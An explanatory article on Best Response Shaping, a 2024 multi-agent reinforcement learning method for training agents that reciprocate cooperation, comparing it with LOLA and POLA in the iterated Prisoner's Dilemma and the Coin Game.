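# Best Response Shaping: training cooperative agents against a best-response opponent

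## Before 2024: why learning agents defect, and how LOLA and POLA taught them to reciprocate

Best Response Shaping (BRS) is a method for training an AI agent to cooperate with another self-interested player so that the other player also does best by cooperating. Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues introduced it in *Best Response Shaping* (2024). The agent trains against a "detective", a neural network that approximates the most profitable reply to whatever the agent does. AI agents that each learn to maximise their own reward tend to end up cheating each other, even where both would gain from cooperating, and BRS belongs to a line of research on this persistent problem.

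### The Prisoner's Dilemma and tit-for-tat

A social dilemma is a game in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but everyone does worse if everyone does this. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Research on BRS and its predecessors mostly uses the payoffs below, with the row player's payoff first. They are all zero or negative, and can be read as years lost to prison.

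| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In this game, defecting always adds 1 to a player's own payoff, and the other player's cooperation always adds 2. So in a single round, each player should defect whatever the other does, and both get −2 when they could have had −1 if both cooperated.

Repetition changes this, because a player's choice now can affect what the other does next. The best-known strategy for the repeated game is tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. It works because it can make cooperation the other player's best response. A best response is the policy that earns a player the most against a given, fixed policy of the other player (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2017, *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement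 learning*). The best response to someone who always defects is to defect. But defecting against a tit-for-tat player gains 1 now and loses 2 in the next round, when that player retaliates, so the best response is to cooperate, provided that a reward in the next round counts for more than half as much as a reward now.

Tit-for-tat won the political scientist Robert Axelrod's tournaments on total score, though it never outscored its opponent in an individual match (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*). Researchers call the general pattern reciprocity-based cooperation. The agent cooperates with those who cooperate and retaliates against those who do not, so the other player does better by cooperating.

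### Why selfish learners end in mutual defection

A learning agent has a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, determine the policy. They can be a short table or the weights of a neural network. The agent's return R is the sum of its rewards over a game, with each step's reward discounted by a factor γ relative to the step before. V is the return that the agent can expect on average. The policy gradient, here in its REINFORCE form, estimates from sampled games how to change θ so that V rises:

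∇V = E[ R · Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ) ]

Here π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability the policy gave the agent's action at step t, ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ, and E is the average over games. The algorithm plays many games, then makes the actions that led to high returns more probable. In practice, researchers subtract a baseline from R so that actions with worse returns than expected become less probable.

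A naive learner applies this rule to its own return and treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment. When two naive learners start out choosing almost at random, neither one's next move depends on what the other just did. Defecting therefore gains a player 1 without reducing its later rewards, so both players' gradients point towards defection.

Let g be the probability that a player cooperates after its opponent cooperates, minus the probability that it cooperates after its opponent defects. This is 1 for a tit-for-tat player and 0 for a random one. Against a player that responds only to the last move, defecting gains 1 and loses 2γg, so with γ = 0.96, a common setting in these experiments, cooperating is better only when g exceeds about 0.52. Naive learning gives a player no incentive to raise its own g, because retaliation is useful only if the opponent learns from it, and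 a naive learner doesn't account for its opponent's learning.

Experiments support this. In 50 training runs by Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost exactly the payoff of permanent mutual defection. Lerer and Peysakhovich started each game as if both players had just cooperated, and their learners could choose tit-for-tat or two other strategies that sustain cooperation. Even so, the learners reliably settled on cooperation only when the payoffs made it the better choice in a single round, in which case the game is no longer a dilemma. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that naive learners could learn tit-for-tat if they started close enough to it, but never did so from a nearly random start. Naive learning can therefore end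 in cooperation, but only from a few starting points. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) again found mutual defection in isolated pairs, though a population of selfish learners could reach cooperation if their learning rates varied.

Rewarding both agents for the sum of their returns makes them cooperate, but it also leaves them open to exploitation. Against a defector, cooperating yields a joint payoff of −3 and defecting yields −4, so an agent that maximises the total will keep cooperating.

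### The Coin Game

Lerer and Peysakhovich devised the Coin Game because they wanted agents to have to learn cooperation as a whole course of behaviour, rather than as a single move as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Later researchers changed the details, and the BRS experiments copy the version of Zhao and colleagues. In that version, a red and a blue player move around a 3×3 grid that always holds one coin, either red or blue. When a player collects it, a coin of the other colour appears. A player gets 1 point for collecting any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2 points.

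To cooperate is to collect only coins of one's own colour, and to defect is to go for every coin. Two players who grab everything average 0, while two perfect cooperators can earn up to a third of a point each per step. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) spells out the link to the Prisoner's Dilemma for the simplified case in which a player picks up a coin at every step. Both players average 0.5 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector averages 1.5 and its victim −0.5. (The figures for the lone defector and the victim seem to count two coins, one of each colour, where the others count one. Per coin they would be 0.75 and −0.25, which leaves the order of the payoffs unchanged.)

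Lerer and Peysakhovich used their original 5×5 board to test agents trained on the joint reward. Two of these agents playing together scored 68 points each per game, compared with 2 each for a pair of selfishly trained agents. But when a joint-reward agent played a selfish one, the selfish agent scored 109 and the joint-reward agent scored −56.

Their solution was to build a tit-for-tat player by hand. They trained one cooperative and one selfish policy, and wrote a rule for switching between them. The agent keeps a running estimate of how much its partner has gained by departing from the cooperative policy. Once the total passes a threshold, the agent plays selfishly for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained. This agent scored 63 with a copy of itself and −14 against a selfish player, so it kept most of the benefit of cooperation and avoided most of the damage. But the designers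 had to decide in advance what counts as cooperation and how to punish defection. Foerster and colleagues objected that this limits the generality of such methods, and wanted reciprocity to come from the learning rule itself.

### LOLA: learning with the opponent's next step in view

Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA) introduced opponent shaping, which trains an agent to account for how its policy changes what the other player learns or does.

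Write θ₁ and V₁ for the agent's parameters and expected return, and θ₂ and V₂ for the opponent's. A naive learner tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the opponent as it now is. A LOLA agent tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its return after the opponent has taken one more learning step, Δθ₂. The agent assumes that the opponent is naive, so that

Δθ₂ = η ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

where η is the opponent's step size and ∇₂ the derivative with respect to θ₂. This step depends on θ₁, since what the opponent finds profitable depends on how the agent plays. That gives the agent its influence.

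For a small step, a first-order expansion gives

V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂) ≈ V₁(θ₁, θ₂) + (Δθ₂)ᵀ ∇₂V₁(θ₁, θ₂)

Foerster and colleagues insert the naive step for Δθ₂ and differentiate with respect to θ₁, treating ∇₂V₁ as a constant. With δ as the agent's own step size, the change in θ₁ becomes

δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

A naive learner would use only the term δ∇₁V₁. In the added term, ∇₂V₁ describes which changes in the opponent's policy would benefit the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, these are changes towards cooperation. The mixed second derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a change in the agent's policy would change the opponent's next learning step. The product of these two derivatives favours changes in the agent's policy that lead a selfish opponent to learn behaviour that benefits the agent.

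Retaliation is such a change. In *LOQA*, which introduces a later shaping method, Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) explain the logic using two players who start by acting randomly. If the agent becomes more likely to defect after the opponent defects, defecting earns the opponent less, so the opponent learns to defect less often. If the agent also answers cooperation with cooperation, the opponent learns to cooperate more. In the terms used above, the agent raises its own g. The added term favours this from the start, long before g is high enough for cooperation to earn more than defection, so the agent does not have to find tit-for-tat by luck.

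In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 per round when they could calculate the derivatives exactly, and −1.17 when they estimated them from sampled games. Foerster and colleagues classed 81% of the play in the exact case as tit-for-tat, against 20.8% for naive learners. The returns are better evidence here than the classification, because the naive learners averaged −1.98, which means they were hardly cooperating.

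A LOLA agent playing a naive learner earned −1.28 to the learner's −1.54, so it lifted both players out of mutual defection but kept the larger share of the gain. (Agents that account for the other's learning can take this much further. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that they learn to extort naive learners, leaving them just enough to make cooperating worthwhile.) Foerster and colleagues also tried an opponent that looked one level deeper, assuming it was facing a LOLA agent. It earned −1.17, less than the −1.04 that a plain LOLA agent gets against another. This suggested that LOLA was hard to exploit, at least for opponents that learn by small gradient steps.

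The evidence from the Coin Game was weaker. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time, or about 60% when they had to infer the opponent's policy from its actions instead of reading its parameters. But Zhao and colleagues later found errors in the game's code, including one that made the red player win every tie, and describe the original results as irreproducible. In their corrected version, LOLA agents quickly learned to always defect.

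### POLA: making the update independent of the parameters

Zhao and colleagues traced part of the problem to parameterisation. Many different sets of parameters can produce exactly the same behaviour, but LOLA takes its steps in parameter space, so two agents that behave identically can behave quite differently after one update. Zhao and colleagues showed this with two neural networks that had the same architecture and policy but different weights.

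They also tested the simplest kind of policy, a table with one number for each of the five situations that a player with one round of memory can face. They passed these numbers through an invertible linear transformation. The agents could still represent every policy, but LOLA no longer found tit-for-tat. The table below gives the agents' learned probability of cooperating, averaged over 20 runs, with payoffs equivalent to those above.

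| Method and policy | First round | Both cooperated | Only the other cooperated | Only the agent cooperated | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive, table | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, transformed table | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| LOLA, neural network | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| POLA, transformed table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
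| POLA, neural network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.45 | 0.02 |

LOLA produces perfect tit-for-tat with a plain table, but with the transformed table the agent cooperates almost only after the other player has taken advantage of it, which is close to the reverse of sensible play.

The repair, proximal LOLA or POLA, replaces the gradient step with a small optimisation problem. The agent looks for the new policy π₁′ that maximises

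V₁(π₁′, π₂′) − β D(π₁ ‖ π₁′)

where π₁ is its old policy, β sets the strength of the penalty, and D measures how far the new policy departs from the old one. The opponent's policy π₂′ is in turn the solution to the same kind of problem from the opponent's side, given π₁′. In their experiments Zhao and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler divergence for D. It compares the action probabilities of the two policies, which they average over situations in the game. Nothing in the problem refers to the parameters except through the behaviour they produce, so agents that behave alike before the update behave alike after it, as long as the problem has a single solution. Zhao and colleagues also prove that LOLA is a special case: it results from replacing D with the squared distance between parameters and approximating both players' objectives to first order.

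Solving the problem exactly is usually impossible, so in practice POLA takes many gradient steps towards the solution. With this approximation, POLA agents using neural networks almost always continued to cooperate after mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But on average they also cooperated 45% of the time after the other player had defected on them.

In the Coin Game, POLA agents with recurrent neural networks, which can remember earlier moves, scored close to the cooperative maximum against each other. Against a fixed program that always took the shortest path to the coin, they scored close to 0, which is about the best possible score against such an opponent. They had therefore learned to cooperate conditionally, in a game where LOLA agents had failed. Training took a lot of computation, with one run lasting about a day on one graphics processor.

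LOLA and POLA agents look only a few learning steps ahead. The original LOLA agent anticipates one learning step of its opponent. POLA agents in the Coin Game anticipated two, or four when they had to infer the opponent's policy. Looking further ahead takes more memory, because the agent has to differentiate through every step, and Zhao and colleagues did not get more consistent cooperation when they tried more than four. A real opponent may train for thousands of steps against an agent whose policy no longer changes, or search directly for the most profitable reply. Foerster and colleagues had already named such search-based exploitation as an open problem in 2017. In the BRS paper, Aghajohari and colleagues found that an opponent of this kind does exploit POLA agents, and they proposed training the agent against an approximation of the best response instead of against the opponent's next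 few steps.

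## April 2024: how Best Response Shaping trains an agent

Training an agent against a best response creates a problem with two levels. As before, θ₁ and V₁ are the agent's parameters and expected return, and θ₂ and V₂ are the opponent's. The opponent looks for

θ₂*(θ₁) = the θ₂ that maximises V₂(θ₁, θ₂)

and the agent looks for

the θ₁ that maximises V₁(θ₁, θ₂*(θ₁))

The opponent treats the agent's policy as fixed, but the agent can't do the same, because the opponent's best response θ₂* changes whenever θ₁ does. To improve, the agent needs to know both the best response to its current policy and how that response would change if the policy changed.

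### A leader and a follower

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower who knows that strategy chooses the best reply. *Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2022) gives an example from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where a leader who commits to tit-for-tat gets the follower to cooperate.

Commitment matters most when both players know how many rounds there will be. Mutual defection is then the only equilibrium, as *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* notes. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both players defect there. That removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. But this reasoning depends on each player switching to a better plan if one is available. An agent whose policy stays fixed after training doesn't switch, so it can still make cooperation worthwhile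 for the other player.

Leading can also bring an unfair advantage. In the battle of the sexes game, two people want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Each gets a payoff of 2 at their own favourite, 1 at the other's and 0 if they eat apart. Whoever commits first gets their favourite. The two-level problem above favours the agent in the same way.

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and their co-authors discuss several earlier designs that also use best responses or a leader and a follower. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO) in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. Each player starts with one random policy and keeps adding new ones, each an approximate best response to a mixture of the other players' existing policies. These existing policies stay fixed while the new one trains, so the training doesn't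 show how the other players would have replied to a different policy. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to any mixture of random players and defectors, so PSRO would add only defectors to the initial random policies.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Bi-level Actor-Critic for Multi-agent Coordination*, train a leader and a follower together, and the follower's network receives the leader's current action as an input. The leader can influence the follower, but only one move at a time. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a follower that sees the leader's current move still gains 1 by defecting. Cooperation is worthwhile because of how the leader will respond in the next round, which the current move doesn't reveal. The BRS detective instead receives information about the agent's whole policy.

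*The Good Shepherd* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) has the design closest to the two-level problem. Its agent keeps its policy fixed while the opponent learns by gradient ascent, for 50 steps in the simplest games. The agent then changes its policy to raise its total return over that course of learning. To find the change, Balaguer and colleagues either differentiate through every learning step or use evolutionary strategies, which test many slightly altered copies of the agent and move towards those that did well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the resulting agent earned significantly more than either tit-for-tat or a LOLA agent. But the opponent must learn again from random parameters for each update to the agent, and the evolutionary version used 1.28 billion steps of play.

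Gerstgrasser and Parkes avoided this repeated learning by training one follower in advance to respond to many leaders. Before each game, the follower receives the leader's answers to a fixed set of questions. If the leader responds only to the other player's last move, three questions are enough: what it does in the first round, after the other player cooperates, and after the other player defects. On the same set of games, this method needed only about 50,000 steps of play. The BRS detective also reads the policy it faces, but it continues to train alongside the agent, and its questions have to work in games with too many situations to list.

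### One training iteration

BRS repeats four steps:

1. The program draws an earlier version of the agent from a replay buffer, which stores past parameters, and adds a little random noise to it. The detective plays this copy and updates θ₂ by policy gradient to raise its own return.
2. The current agent plays the detective and updates θ₁ to raise its own return, taking into account how the detective's moves depend on θ₁.
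3. The agent plays a copy of itself and updates θ₁ again. This is the self-play step.
4. The program adds the new θ₁ to the buffer.

After training, only the agent's policy is kept.

The noisy past agents in the first step expose the detective to a range of policies. A detective trained against only one agent could learn a good reply without using information about that agent's policy. Its moves would then stay the same when the policy changed, so the agent would learn nothing about how its policy affects the detective's moves. In the Coin Game, the buffer held the last 512 versions of the agent, and the noise had a variance of 0.01.

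### The gradient through the detective

The second step extends the ordinary policy gradient. The probability of any particular game is a product of the probabilities of the agent's moves, the opponent's moves and the random events in the environment. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to θ₁ removes every part that doesn't depend on the agent's parameters. With an ordinary opponent, only the agent's own moves remain. But the detective receives the agent's policy as an input, so the probabilities of its moves depend on θ₁ too. The gradient therefore has two terms:

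∇₁V₁ = E[ R₁ · Σₜ ( ∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇₁ log π₂(bₜ | π₁, sₜ) ) ]

Here aₜ is the agent's action and bₜ is the detective's. The first term is the one a naive learner uses. The second changes the agent's policy so that the detective becomes more likely to make the moves that gave the agent high returns. If the agent did well in games where the detective cooperated, the second term favours policies that lead the detective to cooperate.

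Gerstgrasser and Parkes proved that the first term alone can fail against an opponent that immediately plays the best response. They used a variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agent always loses 1 by defecting, even when it defects to punish the opponent. Tit-for-tat is still the agent's optimal policy, because the opponent then always cooperates. But an agent that plays tit-for-tat never encounters a defection, so its games contain no evidence that the threat of punishment works. The agent encounters defections only when it plays another policy, and the opponent then defects whatever the agent does in that round. Punishing the opponent lowers the agent's payoff by 1 without changing what the opponent does, so policy gradient steers the agent away from tit-for-tat.

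A threat is valuable because it prevents defections, and the prevented defections don't appear in sampled games. The second term can capture this value because it measures how the detective's moves depend on the agent's policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In the Coin Game, Aghajohari and colleagues gave each term its own optimiser, which scales the two kinds of update separately.

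### How the detective reads a policy

The detective learns about the agent from its behaviour, using a method that Aghajohari and colleagues call question answering. At each point in a game, the detective simulates short continuations for every action it could take, with the agent playing against a player that acts at random, and records the returns. In the Coin Game, it used 16 samples of four steps each. The detective's network combines these results with its memory of the game so far to choose a move.

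The Prisoner's Dilemma gives a simple example of what the simulations show. Suppose the agent responds only to the other player's last move. As before, g is the probability that it cooperates after cooperation minus the probability that it cooperates after defection. If the simulated player begins by defecting instead of cooperating, it gains 1 immediately and loses an average of 2g in the next step. Later steps are the same on average in both cases, because the player acts at random. So without discounting, the player earns 2g − 1 more by starting with cooperation than with defection. This difference is −1 for an agent that ignores the other player's moves and +1 for a tit-for-tat agent.

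Now suppose a small change in the agent's parameters raises g by 0.1. This shifts the difference between the simulated returns by 0.2 in favour of cooperation. A detective that has learned to use these returns will cooperate a little more often, and the agent gains 2 each time the detective cooperates instead of defecting. The second gradient term attributes this gain to the change in the agent's parameters.

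The agent benefits here because the detective only approximates a best response. An exact best response would switch from constant defection to cooperation as g passed one half, and small changes in g on either side would have no effect. The detective is a neural network whose probabilities change gradually, so even an agent with a low g can learn that raising it would help.

The agent's simulated moves are random draws, so BRS uses an operator that Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018) introduced in *DiCE*. The operator leaves the value of a sampled return unchanged but gives it the correct derivative with respect to the policy.

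Question answering works only if the agent behaves in the simulations as it does in the real game. Gerstgrasser and Parkes tested a leader that could tell questions from real play, because an extra input marked which steps were questions. The leader learned to answer as if it were playing tit-for-tat, and then defected throughout the real game. The BRS simulations start from the current state of the game and have no such marker. An agent with memory might still recognise them, since the other player suddenly starts to move at random.

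### The self-play term

In the third step, the same policy controls both players, and the agent follows the gradient

E[ R₁ · Σₜ ( ∇₁ log π₁(aₜ | sₜ) + ∇₁ log π₁(bₜ | oₜ) ) ]

where oₜ is the game as the second player sees it. In ordinary self-play, each player's return determines how its own moves change. Here the first player's return determines how both players' moves change, so the policy also learns to make moves that benefit its partner.

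Aghajohari and colleagues prove that in a symmetric game, this gradient is proportional to the gradient for self-play with shared rewards, in which both players maximise the sum of their returns. If both use the same policy, swapping their positions turns any game into an equally probable one with the returns exchanged. Each player's expected return is therefore half the expected total, so any policy change that raises the first player's expected return also raises the total.

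The self-play term encourages cooperation in games where the players can gain jointly. It has no effect in a symmetric zero-sum game, where the two returns always add up to 0. The agent's expected return against itself is then 0 for every policy, so the term's gradient is zero.

This term alone could produce an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector. Training against the detective discourages this, because the detective's best response to unconditional cooperation is to exploit it.

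### Six rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma

Aghajohari and colleagues first tried the two-level objective on a six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs given earlier and no discounting. The agent was a small neural network that took only the previous round's moves as input and produced a probability of cooperating.

With so few rounds, a search program could replace the neural detective. The program tried all 64 sequences of moves the opponent could make, sampling the agent's moves from its policy. It then chose the sequence that gave the opponent the highest return, and the agent received its own return from that sequence.

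The agent's moves in the rejected sequences also affect which sequence the search chooses. For example, if the agent retaliates in a branch where the opponent defects, the search may choose a branch where the opponent cooperates. The policy gradient therefore includes all 63 of the agent's moves in the search tree, rather than only the six in the chosen game, so the agent also gets credit for retaliating in branches the search rejected.

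Across 10 training runs, BRS agents learned tit-for-tat. BRS-NOSP agents, which were trained without the self-play term, learned to defect in the first round and copy the other player from then on. Aghajohari and colleagues call this policy cynic tit-for-tat. The total payoffs over six rounds show why the two versions learned different policies.

| Agent's policy | Return of the best reply | Agent's return against it | Agent's return against itself |
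|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | −5 | −8 | −6 |
| Cynic tit-for-tat | −7 | −7 | −12 |

The best reply to both policies is to cooperate for five rounds and defect in the sixth. Retaliation makes defecting unprofitable in the first five rounds, but the agent can't retaliate after the sixth because the game is over. The agent can't protect itself by defecting in the last round too, because it doesn't see the round number.

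Opening with defection gives the agent 0 instead of −1 in the first round, and the opponent −3 instead of −1. The opponent's best reply is still to cooperate, so the agent ends up 1 point better off. But when two cynic tit-for-tat agents meet, both defect in every round, and each gets 6 points less than a tit-for-tat agent gets against itself. If the return against the best-response opponent and the self-play return count equally, tit-for-tat totals −14 and cynic tit-for-tat −19, so adding the self-play term reverses the incentive to open with defection.

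This is good evidence that the objective can produce reciprocity. But the experiment used the search program in place of the detective, so it didn't test whether a neural network can learn to approximate the best response, or whether question answering gives the network enough information.

### Extortion

An agent can take advantage of a best-responding opponent far more systematically than by defecting once. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, showed that one player can force the two players' average payoffs in an indefinitely repeated game to satisfy

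s₁ − P = χ (s₂ − P)

Here s₁ is the extortioner's average payoff, s₂ is the other player's, and P is the payoff for mutual defection. The extortioner's gain over P is χ times the other player's, where the extortion factor χ is greater than 1. Both payoffs are highest when the other player always cooperates, so full cooperation is that player's best response.

Press and Dyson give an example in which each player gets 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. A strategy with χ = 3 cooperates with probability 11/13 after mutual cooperation, 1/2 after the other player alone has defected, 7/26 after it alone has defected, and 0 after mutual defection. Against a fully cooperative opponent, it earns about 3.73 per round and the opponent earns 1.91. Two players who use this strategy eventually defect forever, because neither cooperates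 again after a round of mutual defection. Tit-for-tat belongs to the same family of strategies, with χ = 1, so it divides the gains equally.

Cynic tit-for-tat is not extortion in this strict sense. In the six-round game it leaves both players with −7, and in a very long game the gain from one opening defection becomes negligible. But when Aghajohari and colleagues calculated the returns exactly instead of estimating them from sampled games, BRS-NOSP learned an extortionate policy. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) had already reported what was, to its authors' knowledge, the first learning algorithm to discover extortion.

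This outcome is unsurprising given the two-level objective. A best response treats the agent's policy as fixed, so it cooperates whenever cooperation earns it even slightly more than defection. Press and Dyson point out that an opponent who expects the extortioner to adapt can instead refuse to cooperate, lowering both players' payoffs in the hope of a fairer share. The detective never does this, so training against it gives the agent no incentive to leave the other player more than the minimum needed to secure cooperation. In BRS, the incentive to share the gains comes from the self-play term, because an extortionate agent does badly against itself.

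## April 2024: the Coin Game test against POLA, and what it can show

In the six-round Prisoner's Dilemma, Aghajohari and colleagues used an exhaustive search in place of the detective. They tested the neural detective in the Coin Game, where they compared BRS with POLA, the only earlier method they knew of that reliably taught agents to reciprocate in that game. They copied the set-up of Zhao and colleagues, with a 3×3 grid, 50 steps per game and a discount factor of 0.96. The agent and the detective were both recurrent neural networks, and each training run took 48 hours on a 40-gigabyte share of one graphics processor. They trained three BRS agents from different random seeds. For POLA, whose agents varied more, they ran the published code with six seeds. Each pair of agents then played 32 games. The peer-reviewed Reinforcement Learning Journal published the paper in its 2024 issue.

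Each agent played four opponents. The first, an always-defect program, takes the shortest path to every coin. The second, an always-cooperate program, goes only for coins of its own colour. The third uses Monte Carlo Tree Search (MCTS), a planning method that simulates many continuations of the game against the agent before choosing each move. The fourth is a copy of the agent.

### Why measure against a best response

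In the Coin Game, unlike in a zero-sum game where one player's gain is the other's loss, a higher score doesn't necessarily mean a stronger player. Which of two agents looks better can depend entirely on the opponent. Two unconditional cooperators each earn 0.34 points per step, about as much as the game allows, but an unconditional cooperator loses 0.31 points per step against a defector.

Aghajohari and colleagues argue that the return against a best response is a reasonable way to compare agents. A selfish opponent with enough time to learn should end up playing something close to a best response, so this return predicts how an agent would do against a capable, selfish player. It also exposes two simple failures, always cooperating and always defecting, because a best response defects against both.

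Researchers had already used this kind of test in zero-sum games. *Approximate Exploitability* (2022) introduced a search-based algorithm that learns a best response to a fixed agent, because ordinary match results are a poor guide to the worst case. In a zero-sum game the agent loses whatever the best response gains, but in the Coin Game both can gain, so a high return for the opponent isn't in itself a bad sign. The test can miss extortion, because an extortionate agent also gets a high return against a best response. Matching the agent against a copy of itself helps to catch this, since two extortionate agents do badly together.

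### The results

The scores below are the agent's average points per step.

| Opponent | BRS agent | POLA agent | Unconditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Always-defect | −0.11 | −0.03 | −0.31 |

MCTS cooperated fully with the BRS agents, and each side earned close to 0.34. Against the POLA agents, MCTS defected and earned more than the always-cooperate program did. A selfish opponent that can plan ahead therefore has a reason to cooperate with a BRS agent but defect against a POLA agent.

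An opponent that always defects exploits POLA less than BRS, whereas one that chooses when to defect exploits POLA more. Over a 50-step game against always-defect, a POLA agent loses about 1.5 points, a BRS agent 5.5 and an unconditional cooperator 15.5. The POLA figure looks solid, since Aghajohari and colleagues got the same result, −0.03 points per step, when they tested ten POLA agents for their LOQA paper.

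The averages for POLA also combine two kinds of agent. Two of the six agents exploited the always-cooperate program and other POLA agents, and couldn't cooperate with themselves. MCTS didn't outscore these two, but their games with it weren't cooperative either. The other four cooperated with themselves, but MCTS and some other POLA agents exploited them. Four self-play scores near 0.34 and two near zero would average about 0.23, so the self-play score in the table may not describe any individual POLA agent well.

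### How the agents respond to a defection

Aghajohari and colleagues also examined the games between BRS and POLA agents. They counted a player as defecting in a turn if it took the other player's coin, and as cooperating if it didn't. The table gives the share of cases in which each kind of agent cooperated.

| Situation | BRS | POLA |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 0.996 | 0.561 |
| After the opponent cooperated | 0.989 | 0.871 |
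| After the opponent defected | 0.260 | 0.135 |
| After the opponent defected and the agent had cooperated | 0.160 | 0.694 |

The last row shows only responses to a defection that the agent hadn't matched. BRS agents retaliated in 798 of 950 such cases, and POLA agents in 22 of 72. POLA agents look stricter in the third row, but that row includes cases in which the agent was already defecting, and POLA agents defected a lot.

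These rates help explain why MCTS cooperated with the BRS agents and cheated the POLA agents. The Coin Game has the same stakes as the Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation was the better choice only if g, the difference between the agent's rates of cooperation after cooperation and after defection, exceeded about 0.52. The second and last rows give a g of about 0.83 for BRS and 0.18 for POLA. The calculation is rough because coins take a varying number of steps to reach and the agents remember more than the last move, but the two values are far apart and on opposite sides of the threshold.

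The third row helps to explain the always-defect result. An agent's loss against a constant defector depends on how often it goes back to cooperating. An unconditional cooperator loses 0.31 per step. If losses are proportional to the rate of cooperation, an agent that cooperates 26% of the time loses about 0.08 per step, and one that cooperates 13.5% of the time loses about 0.04. The measured losses were 0.11 and 0.03. POLA agents often don't retaliate after a first defection but seldom cooperate during a long run of defections, so they are vulnerable mainly to an opponent that defects occasionally.

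BRS agents broke cooperation only 72 times, about one-thirteenth as often as POLA agents did, which leaves few cases for judging how POLA agents retaliate. If those cases were independent, the true retaliation rate could plausibly be between about 20% and 42%, still far below the 84% for BRS. A more serious problem is that some of the 72 defections may have been late punishments for something the POLA agent did earlier, since BRS agents rarely defected unprovoked. Cooperating after a deserved punishment is a sensible way to stop further retaliation, and the published counts don't separate these cases from unprovoked attacks. The MCTS result doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence that POLA agents retaliate too weakly.

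### What each part of the training contributes

Aghajohari and colleagues repeated the training without the replay buffer and the added noise, so the detective trained only against the current agent. The results varied more between runs but were otherwise close to those of full BRS. This is surprising, because the buffer is meant to stop the detective from learning one fixed reply. A likely reason is that the agent keeps changing, so the detective trains against a range of policies anyway. Aghajohari and colleagues warn that even the buffer may not supply enough variety in more complex games.

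Removing the self-play term, which produced agents called BRS-NOSP, changed much more. These agents earned a high return against MCTS, while MCTS earned considerably less than it did against full BRS agents. MCTS still did better than a constant defector would, but it had to cooperate a great deal to get a little cooperation back. BRS-NOSP agents also exploited the always-cooperate program and failed to cooperate with copies of themselves, whereas full BRS agents cooperated with both.

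Training against an approximate best response is enough to produce an agent that makes cooperation worthwhile for the other player, but the agent keeps most of the benefit. The self-play term makes the division fairer and leads copies of the agent to cooperate with each other. It can't teach retaliation, because punishing a copy lowers the joint return, so BRS agents' resistance to defectors must come from training against the detective.

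The BRS-NOSP runs also used a higher learning rate and a buffer of 2,048 past agents instead of 512. These settings probably don't explain the whole difference, because the six-round Prisoner's Dilemma showed the same pattern with equal learning rates and no buffer. A more useful experiment, which is missing, would keep the detective but drop the gradient through it. Ordinary policy gradient can also teach an agent to defect against a defector, so the ablations don't show how much of the reciprocity in the Coin Game depends on the gradient through the detective, the method's most distinctive part.

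### How much the MCTS result proves

MCTS only approximates a best response, so a deeper search or a specially trained opponent might find a profitable way to defect against BRS, even though MCTS found none. A better search could only strengthen the finding about POLA, because MCTS already earned more against it than full cooperation does, which shows that full cooperation isn't the best response.

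An exact best response could almost certainly gain a little by taking any coin it could reach on the last step, because the agent can't punish a defection then, as in the sixth round of the short Prisoner's Dilemma. But one coin in 50 steps is worth only 0.02 per step. The claim that full cooperation is the best response to BRS agents is probably close to true over most of the game, and the retaliation rates are separate evidence for it.

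If the aim is to withstand selfish players in general, MCTS is a fair test, because a deployed agent can't control how hard its opponents optimise. The test may still seem unfair to POLA, which prepares an agent for an opponent that takes only a few learning steps, while BRS trains against one that optimises harder, as MCTS does. The BRS agents had never played against MCTS either, but its simulated games resemble the ones the detective uses to learn about the agent's policy. The test is less informative about which method does better against ordinary learners, and the experiments included no opponent that was still learning.

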